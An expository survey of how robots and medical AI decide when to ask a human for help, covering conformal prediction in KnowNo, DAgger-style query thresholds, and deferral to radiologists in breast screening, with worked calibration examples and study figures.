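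In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the decision to call a human depends on a general reward model, not on the robot's policy. The model uses camera images and the instruction to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. The robot calls when this estimate drops sharply, for example because an object has slipped, or when it stops rising for a long time. On four simulated tasks, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a call and the share of successful runs that didn't) was at least 0.96 with the best settings for each task. The same settings also worked across tasks and after the robot was retrained, whereas a threshold on ensemble disagreement usually needs adjusting. The drawback is that the estimate drops only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable if the robot drops a block but not if it drops a glass.

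The threshold in *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts as a quantile, then changes depending on what the expert does after a call. If the expert first has to undo the robot's last movement, the call came too late, and the threshold goes down. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the call came too early, and the threshold goes up. Early calls fill the training data with things the robot can already do, while late calls may miss the part the robot needs to learn.

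Other systems interpret the warning signs differently or hand over to a model instead of a person. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small network on how a robot model's uncertainty changes from step to step, and reports better results than a threshold on a single value. *ARMADA* (2025), a system for several robots, detects failures with nearly 95% accuracy on average and cuts the rate of human intervention by more than half compared with earlier methods. In *WISER-RL* (2026), a GPT model takes over the rest of the attempt when sampled actions disagree, so the limit on calls no longer depends on a person's time.

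### When conditions change

A time budget sets how often the robot asks, but not how much risk remains when it doesn't ask. With the quantile threshold, the robot asks in the worst 1% of states, whether they are dangerous or only slightly worse than the others.

Suppose a warehouse robot takes 10,000 steps a day and has a budget for calling a person on 1% of them, or 100 steps. On a normal day, 80 steps would fail without help. Assume, generously, that the robot's score ranks those 80 above all the others, so it calls for help on all of them and on 20 harmless steps. One day a supplier changes its packaging, and 500 steps would fail without help. The table compares keeping the old threshold with adjusting it to stay within the budget. It assumes that 20 harmless steps always score above the old threshold. The last row is for a robot that has become much better at its job.

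| Steps that would fail | Calls at the old threshold | Calls within the budget | Failures missed within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 500 | 520 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 25 | 100 | 0 |

With the new packaging, the robot either calls five times as often as the person agreed to or lets 400 failures happen. Only 5% of the improved robot's calls within the budget are necessary, so the person may stop taking them seriously.

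ThriftyDAgger would probably have both problems, one after the other. It sets its threshold from past states, so the new packaging would first cause many more calls. As the new states enter the record, the quantile would rise and the calls would fall back towards 1%. This does no harm if the person's corrections teach the robot to handle the packaging quickly enough. But the calls would fall even if the robot hadn't learned, so a supervisor can't take the fall as a sign that it has.

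Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then act alone in states where it would have called for help during the day, even though those states are no safer at night. Under the cost model from the introduction, a staff shortage is a good reason to ask less often, because each query takes up a larger share of the available operators' time. But the robot should then compare acting alone with a cautious default, and ThriftyDAgger doesn't include one.

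In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to move a cup to one place, then had the expert move it somewhere else from the fifth round on. The robot using EnsembleDAgger asked for help only when its three networks disagreed and a classifier also predicted that the expert would act differently. The networks had all learned the old goal, so they were unlikely to disagree. The share of steps with human help stayed near 30%, while at the worst point the ensemble's range of likely actions never contained the expert's action.

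The researchers' method, ConformalDAgger, compares each correction with the robot's prediction and widens the robot's range of likely actions after errors. It aims for a target error rate instead of a fixed number of calls for help. When the goal moved, the share of steps with human help rose from about 20% to 60%, and the range missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time. ConformalDAgger was better calibrated than EnsembleDAgger, which kept the workload down but became badly overconfident. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead of the goal, the two methods performed about equally well.

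ConformalDAgger detected the new goal partly because the expert also stepped in at random in 20% of steps, without waiting for a call. A confident robot that gets human input only when it calls would lack this evidence. TimelyDAgger has a similar gap because its threshold doesn't change after an attempt without a call. If the threshold is so high that the robot never calls, it will stay that high.

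A robot that can exceed its budget also needs a default action for when nobody answers. The robots in the ten-person study stood still until their turn came, which is safe for an arm holding a ring. In Fleet-DAgger, a robot that asks for help and doesn't get it keeps following its own policy unless it has already failed. A change in conditions can make many robots uncertain at once, as the San Francisco blackout did to many of Waymo's robotaxis. If that happened to all 100 robots, the ten supervisors would help the ten highest-ranked, and the other 90 would keep following a policy they had just flagged as doubtful.

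## Robots that set their threshold from a target error rate

KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, uses a target error rate instead of a time budget. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, which determines how many questions the robot asks.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The instruction doesn't say which bowl, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. KnowNo handles this as follows:

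1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next steps.
2. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels the options A to E.
3. The language model has to name the correct option with a single letter. The probabilities it gives the five letters are the options' scores.
4. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off.
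5. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The trigger for asking a human is therefore one model's scores, not disagreement in an ensemble. Scoring single letters also avoids a bias against long sentences, whose probability shrinks with every extra word. But language models are often confident and wrong, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to find a cut-off that meets the target error rate despite this.

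### Setting the cut-off by hand

Conformal prediction needs a calibration set, which is a collection of cases like those the robot will meet, each labelled with the correct option. The designer runs the language model on every case and records the score it gives the correct option. Suppose there are nine cases, with these scores:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15

If the user wants to keep the correct option 80% of the time, the cut-off is the second-lowest of the nine scores, 0.30. If a new case comes from the same source as those nine, its correct option's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. That score falls below 0.30 only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/10.

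For N cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the method subtracts each score from 1, so that a high number means the model did badly. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one at this position, rounded up:

*(N + 1) × (1 − ε)*

Call that value q. The cut-off is 1 − q, and the guarantee is:

*probability that the surviving options include the correct one ≥ 1 − ε*

In the example, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, the eighth-lowest value is 0.70, and the cut-off is 0.30. The argument depends only on the ranking, so it holds even if the scores are useless as probabilities. A bad model gives correct options low scores, which lowers the cut-off, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

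A stricter target has the same effect. The table applies three targets to three new instructions:

| Instruction | Two highest scores | 70% target, cut-off 0.45 | 80% target, cut-off 0.30 | 90% target, cut-off 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring me the Coke | 0.92, 0.04 | Act | Act | Act |
| Put the Coke in the drawer | 0.60, 0.25 | Act | Act | Ask |
| Place the bowl in the microwave | 0.50, 0.35 | Act | Ask | Ask |

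A 95% target would need the tenth value (9.5, rounded up), but there are only nine, so the system would have to keep every option and ask a human every time. Avoiding this at a 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases.

An unlucky calibration set can still produce a cut-off that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter version of the guarantee, which holds with 99% probability for the set they collected. To meet a target of 85%, they had to aim for about 89%.

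The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of cases, so the error rate can exceed the target for some of them. In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulated robot arm to abstain when an action looked unsafe, so that at most 5% of the actions it carried out would be unsafe. They repeated the calibration on many random splits of their data. When ten tasks shared one cut-off, the arm stayed within the limit in 94% of splits overall, but in only 71% for the task with a ketchup bottle. When each task had its own cut-off, the arm stayed within the limit in at least 93% of splits for every task.

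### How many questions KnowNo asked

When a user sets a robot's target error rate, how often the robot asks for help depends largely on how ambiguous the instructions are. In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls with a target success rate of 85%. It asked for help 18% of the time when an instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, 69% of the time when the position was vague, such as "next to", and 79% of the time when the number was vague, such as "a few blocks".

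Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several ways to choose the options without calibration. The simplest used the same scores and added options, highest score first, until the scores added up to more than the target success rate. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than this method.

Another method, a kind of ensemble, queried the same language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and scored each option by how often the model chose it. This did well at less strict targets but took 20 times as much computation. In some cases none of the 20 answers was right, so the correct option scored zero and stayed excluded even when the target error rate was lowered. The researchers acknowledge that varying the prompt is weaker than training separate models.

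They also tried prompting the model to list the plausible options itself, which performed worst. Prompting it to answer "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some success rates but gave the user no way to choose the rate.

The table shows two tests with physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. In the second, a mobile robot fetched and put away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted the uncalibrated method so that it should produce correct plans as often as KnowNo.

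| Test | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with a question, KnowNo | Steps with a question, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 72% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 81% |

Each reduction is 14 percentage points, within the 10–24% range the researchers report across their tests. The robots still relied heavily on people. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the food-sorting attempts, and only 41% of the plans were correct without help.

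In the kitchen, the robot completed far fewer tasks than the 85% target because its arm succeeded at the chosen step only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of a step but not its execution. It also assumes that the description of the scene is correct. If the camera software misses the plastic bowl, the language model receives a description with only one bowl, and nothing prompts the robot to ask which bowl is meant. In the sorting test, the software often confused peanut butter with a meat patty, so the researchers kept such items apart.

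GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E. When it replaced the original language model, 87% of the plans were still correct, but the robot asked a question in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

### Tasks with several steps

If a task has ten steps and the robot keeps the right option at each step with an independent probability of 95%, it keeps the right option at all ten only about 60% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent. Each action changes the scene the robot sees next, so the ranking argument no longer holds.

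KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each calibration task by the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, so a task with scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.75 gets 0.40. It then ranks the tasks by these scores, finds the cut-off as before, and applies it at every step. If the correct option's lowest score in a new task reaches the cut-off, its other scores do too, so the robot keeps the correct option at every step. The robot doesn't need to know the later steps in advance.

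The calibration tasks cover cases in which every earlier step was correct. Once a robot makes a mistake, it is no longer in such a case, but the task already counts as a failure in the proof.

The lowest of many scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so long tasks push the cut-off down and lead to more questions at every step. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, used this calibration for missions in a simulated grid of rooms and objects. As the target rose, so did the share of steps with a question:

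| Target | 85% | 90% | 95% | 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a question | 3.7% | 7.2% | 12.7% | 14.4% |

Wang and colleagues reduced the number of questions by training the language model with an added penalty whenever both the correct action and a wrong one were above the cut-off. At the 95% target, the share of steps with a question fell from 12.7% to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without any question rose from 41% to 50%.

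### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The ranking argument holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Suppose the robot in the nine-case example moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar utensils, where the correct option scores below 0.30 half the time. The cut-off stays at 0.30, so the robot drops the correct option in 50% of cases instead of 20%. It might not ask more often, because when it is confident in a wrong option, only that option passes the cut-off.

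The effect of a shift depends on what the calibration data left out. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback* tested this with a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures.

In that 2025 paper, the simulated runs started in either the upper or the lower half of a room. When all the collected data came from the lower half, the miss rate rose as more of the test runs started in the upper half. When a quarter of the data came from the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix of test runs. The calibration set therefore needs examples of each kind of failure, but not necessarily in the same proportions as the test runs.

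Some shifts between calibration and testing do little harm. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner on keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Its plans were correct in 98.1% of missions, above the 95% target, and it asked questions at 6% of steps. But the types of mission were the same, and the guarantee did not cover the new objects.

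A robot can respond by continuing to adjust during use, as ConformalDAgger, described in the previous section, does. However, Zhao and colleagues prove only that ConformalDAgger's error rate approaches the target in the long run, so it could still make many errors just after a change.

### Recalibrating after the robot learns

When a robot learns from corrections, the scores its threshold depends on change. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore recalibrate after each round of learning. Their robot stores an expert's corrections in a memory and looks up similar examples before it acts. A small network predicts how far the robot's next action will be from the expert's, and the robot asks the expert for help when this prediction exceeds a threshold.

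The calibration counts failed tasks directly:

1. Run the robot on a fresh set of tasks with each candidate threshold, and count the failures.
2. Calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the user's limit.
3. Keep the thresholds for which this probability is very small.
4. Among those, choose the one with the fewest questions.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 20%, and the designer runs 100 calibration tasks at each of ten thresholds, with an overall 10% chance of wrongly accepting any of them. Each threshold then has to pass at the 1% level. A threshold with ten failures passes, because a robot with a true failure rate of 20% would have ten or fewer failures only 0.6% of the time. A threshold with eleven failures doesn't pass, because the chance of eleven or fewer is 1.3%. Every recalibration takes 1,000 runs, and a physical robot could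 do damage in the ones that fail.

In simulation, Liu and colleagues met their target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task type. In the other, the success rate was 78.9% against a target of 80%. With one of the models, asking an expert (here another trained program) for help at 49% of decisions raised the average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random raised it to 65.5%. On the longest tasks, the target was only 40% success, and the robot asked at 66% of its decisions to reach 42.7%. A robot that always asks fails as often as its expert, so a weak expert can make a strict target impossible to meet.

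The choice of signal also affected the number of questions. When the robot used the entropy of its own action probabilities instead of the trained network, it asked at 59% of its decisions and succeeded slightly less often. Singh and colleagues found that disagreement between candidate actions can be an even worse signal. When they generated the candidates by adding random noise to one proposed action, the distance between candidates had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with unsafe behaviour. Disagreement did provide some information about safety when the candidates came from the robot's own probabilities.

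### Questions and requests to take over

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever option the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A language model scores these descriptions and a "none of the above" option against the instruction. If one movement passes the cut-off, the robot makes it. If several options pass, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take control and show it what to do.

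Yuan and colleagues also calibrate the set to include every suitable option. KnowNo only requires the set to include one, so it can guess what the user wants without asking. One user told the kitchen robot to put a soda in the drawer, and happened to mean the top drawer. The robot didn't ask which drawer, because the language model was biased towards top drawers and only the top one passed the cut-off.

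With a target of 85%, people had to intervene in 6% of steps when the robot moved a cup and 5% when it inserted a block. With EnsembleDAgger, which asks a human when its networks disagree, the figures were 16% and 26%. The comparison favors the new method because it counts a typed question as a single step of human effort. The system recalibrates after learning from the interventions.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

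KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option if it is there. Otherwise the person's mistakes add to the system's:

*failure rate ≤ ε + share of tasks with a question × chance of a wrong answer*

Suppose a robot with a target error rate of 15% asks questions in 40% of one-step tasks, and one with a target of 5% asks in 80%. If people answer wrongly 5% of the time, the failure rate is at most 17% with the looser target and 9% with the stricter one, so the stricter target is better. But if the extra questions tire people and their error rate rises to 20%, the stricter target's limit becomes 5% + 16% = 21%, which is higher than the looser target's 17%. A designer who tightens the target without measuring how often people answer wrongly could therefore make the robot less reliable.

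Many of KnowNo's questions are about what the speaker meant, which the speaker usually knows. A person may be unable to answer other kinds of questions, such as whether a bowl is safe to heat, much as the crew of Air France 447 could not settle a disagreement between their instruments. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists later work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones.

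The wording of the robot's question matters too. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people answer correctly and doesn't address how to make its questions easy to answer. A short list of options may make them easier. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which experts were more accurate when they had to choose from the conformal set than when they could choose an option outside it. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how people use these sets.

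Some designers limit a robot's questions by assigning a penalty to interruptions. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks when the entropy of its beliefs about the user's goal exceeds this penalty multiplied by the logarithm of the number of goals. With four equally likely goals, it asks if the penalty is below 1. If one goal has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, it asks only if the penalty is below about 0.42. This rule reserves questions for uncertain cases but doesn't guarantee any error rate.

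### When no option is right

If the correct option is missing from the list, the person is supposed to halt the robot, but someone in a hurry might pick the closest option instead. The guarantee still holds because it already counts the task as a failure, but the robot can start a fire when it could have stopped harmlessly. The target error rate treats both outcomes as equally bad, whereas in the cost model from the introduction, a larger loss lowers the threshold for stopping.

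The person can stop the robot only if it asks. If the metal bowl is the only option that passes the cut-off, the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

Singh and colleagues calibrated on unsafe actions instead of failed tasks, and their simulated robot arm abstained as its cautious default. It abstained from about a fifth of its decisions, and the share of its executed actions that were unsafe fell from 8.6% to 3.1%. The method didn't require a person to answer questions, but it depends on the arm being able to stop safely.

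## Breast screening and learned deferral to radiologists

Singh and colleagues' robot arm could abstain when it was unsure, but a breast-screening programme must either recall each woman for further tests or tell her that her mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks normal. Recalling every woman with an unclear mammogram would be a cautious default, but recalls already cause a lot of needless worry. At the centre in the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, only about 22% of the women recalled in routine screening had cancer.

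Many programmes therefore use two readers for each mammogram. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) reports that the UK's National Health Service (NHS) does this and has an arbitration panel settle some of the cases. One service in the study sends a case to arbitration when the two readers disagree about recalling the woman, and another does so whenever either reader wants a recall. Germany uses the second rule. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a case that either radiologist finds suspicious goes to a conference of both readers and a head radiologist.

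The two readers work like a small ensemble of models, and sending a case to arbitration corresponds to asking a human. Under both rules, a case goes no further if both readers call the mammogram normal, so the arbitration panel never sees a cancer that both miss.

A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found three main ways to add AI to double reading. The AI can act as the second reader, decide how many people need to read a mammogram, or mark suspicious areas and leave the decision to people. It can also be a third reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the cases with the AI's highest risk score were then added to the consensus meeting.

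### AI as the second reader

The NHS has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and Xi and Golden cite a projection that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028. Replacing one of the two readers with AI is an obvious way to save radiologists' time. Xi and Golden work at Google, which developed the AI system in the two NHS studies they describe.

One of these, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used past screening records to calculate the effect on workload:

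| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitration reads | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total, in equivalent reads | 288,616 | 195,983 |

If one arbitration read counts as five ordinary ones, total reading time falls by 32%, but arbitration's share of it rises from 13% to 32%. Some services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitration, so AI could reduce their workload while giving the arbitrators 60% more work. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, retrospective simulations can underestimate how often AI and human readers disagree, so the real increase may be larger.

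In the same calculation, the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women rose from 8.7 to 10.2 at services that arbitrate every recall, and from 8.5 to 10.2 at services that arbitrate only disagreements. But the study didn't test what arbitrators do when one of the two opinions comes from an AI.

### How arbitrators respond to the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this on mammograms from 50,000 women at two NHS services, of which 45,602 met the study's criteria. One arm kept the original decisions of both human readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Under the services' own rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration.

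Twenty-two accredited readers arbitrated these cases in pairs, as a clinical panel would. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's output and the regions it highlighted. The researchers had 39 months of follow-up on each woman, so they also knew about interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, and cancers found at the next screening.

With AI as the second reader, sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of women without cancer who were not recalled) were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. Human reads fell by an estimated 46%, and reading time by 36–44%. Arbitration removed many of the AI's false alarms.

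However, the arbitrators overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. Most were interval or next-round cancers, which are hard to spot. The 93 cases are about 2 per 1,000 women screened, compared with the 8.5 to 8.7 per 1,000 that double reading detected in the other NHS study. These overruled recalls help explain why the gain in detection looked larger before real arbitrators took part.

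The 93 cases are probably an upper limit on the cancers that could have been found earlier. A tumour diagnosed two years later may have been too small for the follow-up tests to confirm at the time. The figure is also only a count, and calculating an error rate would require the number of correct AI flags that the arbitrators accepted.

Arbitrators have good reason to be sceptical of AI flags, because most are false alarms. In the GEMINI study, senior readers reviewed 1,345 extra cases that an AI had flagged and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Only 0.8% of the flagged cases were therefore found to be cancer. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers, but would have raised that share only to 1.1%.

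Readers in GEMINI dismissed over half of the flagged cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI couldn't take into account. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine read, which averages 59 seconds. The study treats this as a sign that senior readers can assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. That may be right, but the number of cancers found after recall can't show how many of the 1,290 women whose cases were dismissed had an early cancer. In the NHS study, such cancers appeared only with long follow-up.

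Xi and Golden suggest research on building readers' trust and on making the AI's results easier to explain. More trust alone could do harm, because arbitrators who accepted more of the AI's flags would also recall more healthy women. Explanations would help if they let arbitrators tell the 93 correct flags from the false ones.

### Letting AI read only the cases it is confident about

A programme can let the AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to radiologists, instead of adding an AI opinion to every case. The programme then needs a measure of when the AI is reliable.

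Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, estimated uncertainty without training an ensemble. They ran a single network several times on the same region of a mammogram, randomly leaving out some of its layers each time. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the outputs or by the entropy of their average. Across all regions, the network caught 92.1% of the malignant ones. In the half of regions with the lowest uncertainty, it caught about 97% of the malignant ones.

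In 2025, the same researchers used this idea to share the reading between AI and radiologists. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the test on about 41,500 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. The AI gives each mammogram a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty score, and the system works as follows:

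1. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.
2. If it isn't, the AI decides alone. It recalls the woman if the probability of malignancy is above a second threshold.

The researchers compared eight measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. Like the averaged prediction in the introduction's coin example, this measure doesn't distinguish disagreement between models from chance, so the system hands both kinds of case to radiologists.

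The researchers set both thresholds on half of the mammograms and tested them on the other half. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, a summary of the study, also gives figures for two alternatives. One uses AI alone, and the other ignores uncertainty and sends the mammograms with the highest malignancy scores to radiologists.

| Method | Share that radiologists read | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers detected per 1,000 |
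|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI when confident, otherwise radiologists | 61.9% | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| AI alone | 0% | 52.8 | similar |
| Radiologists for the highest scores | 91.1% | similar | similar |

Most of the reduction in radiologists' reading comes from the uncertainty score. Without it, they would still have to read 91% of the mammograms, rather than 62%, to keep recalls and detection at the usual level.

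Only one cancer detected in the original screening would have been missed because of a confident AI prediction. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious in the 52-year-old woman's mammogram, but the second did, and she was recalled after arbitration. The AI's uncertainty score was 0.57, on a scale where a 50% probability scores 1. A probability of about 13% gives that score, so "certain" here means only that the score was below the chosen threshold.

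The AI's confidence was also a reasonable guide to who should read a mammogram. When the AI was uncertain, it caught fewer cancers than the radiologists did at the same specificity. When it was certain, it caught 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists caught 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the test half contained only about 180 cancers, so the comparison could easily have missed a small difference.

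The test also used the radiologists' original decisions, made while reading the full mix of mammograms. Under the new system, a larger share of the mammograms they read would be difficult, because women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. Their accuracy might change, and a 38% cut in mammograms might save less than 38% of their time. All the mammograms came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, and were taken from 2003 to 2018. When Google ran its own system at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect care, the researchers found a distribution shift between the older training data and current mammograms. They had to monitor recall rates and adjust the thresholds.

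In the Dutch test, AI alone would have made 19% of the recall decisions, or about 4.5 per 1,000 women. Sarah Verboom, the lead researcher, notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. She suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls, which would add less than half a percentage point to the share of mammograms they read. However, they might overrule correct recalls, as the NHS arbitrators did.

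### Learning when the person is more likely to be right

Uncertainty shows that the AI may be wrong, but handing the case over helps only if the radiologist is more likely to be right. Learning to defer makes this comparison directly. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version, which has two parts. A classifier predicts the label, and a deferral rule r decides who handles the case. The rule is 0 if the classifier's answer stands and 1 if the case goes to the expert. Training tries to minimise the errors of the whole team:

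*loss = average of (1 − r) × [classifier wrong] + r × [expert wrong]*

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The classifier's mistakes count only on the cases it keeps, so a classifier that can't do well on every case does best by focusing on cases the expert finds hard. The ideal rule defers when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's most likely label.

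Suppose a machine and a radiologist have these chances of being right about two mammograms:

| | Machine | Radiologist | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram 1 | 60% | 55% | Machine |
| Mammogram 2 | 90% | 97% | Radiologist |

A rule based on the machine's uncertainty would hand mammogram 1 to the radiologist and keep mammogram 2, giving 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 expected errors, more than the 0.50 expected from the machine alone. Learning to defer keeps mammogram 1, although the machine is much less certain about it, and hands over mammogram 2, giving 0.40 + 0.03 = 0.43 expected errors.

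A network can't learn from this loss directly, because a small change in its weights usually changes no decision and so leaves the loss the same. Mozannar and Sontag therefore introduced a smooth substitute in 2020. The network treats "defer" as one more label, and its probabilities for all the labels add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is:

*−log(probability of the true label) − [expert right] × log(probability of "defer")*

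The second term rewards deferring on cases like those the expert got right. With enough data, this loss is lowest when the network outputs the true label probabilities and the expert's chance of being right, each divided by the sum of them all. For mammogram 1, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55 become 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35. The first label has the highest value, so the machine decides. For mammogram 2, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.97 become 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49. The expert's value is now the highest, so the case goes to the radiologist.

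CoDoC, an earlier design by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), applies the same comparison to an existing AI. It uses only the AI's confidence score, not the image. From past cases with known outcomes, CoDoC learns at which scores clinicians' decisions were more reliable than the AI's, and it defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. A hospital can add CoDoC to a commercial product without retraining the product, but CoDoC can't distinguish between two mammograms with the same score.

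The basic loss doesn't include the radiologist's time, so the system would defer even if the radiologist were only slightly more accurate. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) allows for a fixed penalty for each use of an expert. With a penalty equal to a tenth of an error, sending mammogram 2 to the radiologist gives a loss of 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. Leaving it with the machine gives a loss of 0.10, so the machine decides both cases.

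The basic loss also treats all errors alike. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so a reader who called every mammogram normal would be right over 99% of the time. A screening programme therefore has to give a missed cancer much more weight than an unnecessary recall, or set limits on each, as the Dutch researchers did.

Training a system to defer to an expert requires the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. When there are several experts, standard methods ask all of them about every training case. DeSalvo and colleagues propose an algorithm that asks at most one expert per case, and is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration differ about that expert. It matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the expert queries. It reduces queries during training but doesn't reduce how often the finished system defers. Programmes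 with double reading already record two people's decisions on every mammogram, so they have less need for this algorithm.

### Readers who get tired

In the examples so far, the radiologist has a fixed accuracy on each case. Mou and colleagues cite an experiment in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning, so the share of healthy women the radiologists would have recalled rose from 17% to 28%. If the radiologist's accuracy on mammogram 2 fell by the same 11 percentage points, from 97% to 86%, the machine should keep that case too.

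Mou and colleagues therefore make the deferral rule depend on time. Their network retains information from earlier cases and takes as input whether the expert's most recent known result was right or wrong. It was more accurate than standard learning to defer in three tests with simulated experts: object recognition, chest X-ray diagnosis and hate speech detection. The object recognition simulation reproduced the changes in accuracy of real annotators, some of whom got more than 10 percentage points worse between the first and second half of a session.

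The system gets evidence of the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert seems tired, it gets no new evidence when the expert recovers after lunch, though it may have learned this pattern in training. In screening, the evidence also arrives too late to help during the radiologist's shift. A wrong recall may become apparent within weeks, but a missed cancer can take years to appear. Mou and colleagues tested late and missing feedback, but only in simulation.

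FALCON, by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, doesn't wait for evidence of mistakes. It predicts the expert's accuracy from the number of cases they have already handled in the session. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. One of the example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, gives these values:

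| Cases the expert has handled | 0 | 10 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 72% |

If the machine is right 80% of the time on every case, the expert is the better choice for about the first 82 cases they handle. But each case deferred to the expert makes them less accurate on later ones. If the machine is right 95% of the time on the morning's cases and 50% on the afternoon's, the system should save the expert for the afternoon, even though a fresh expert would be slightly more accurate than the machine in the morning too.

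FALCON learns this kind of planning by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for each correct decision, whether by the machine or the expert, and a penalty if the share of deferred cases falls outside a lower and an upper limit. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the machine handles about 40% of cases. The limits apply to the average over many sessions, so a single session can fall outside them. Zhang and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases to read instead of the usual 50 or so. A hospital that wants to protect radiologists from such days would need a separate daily limit.

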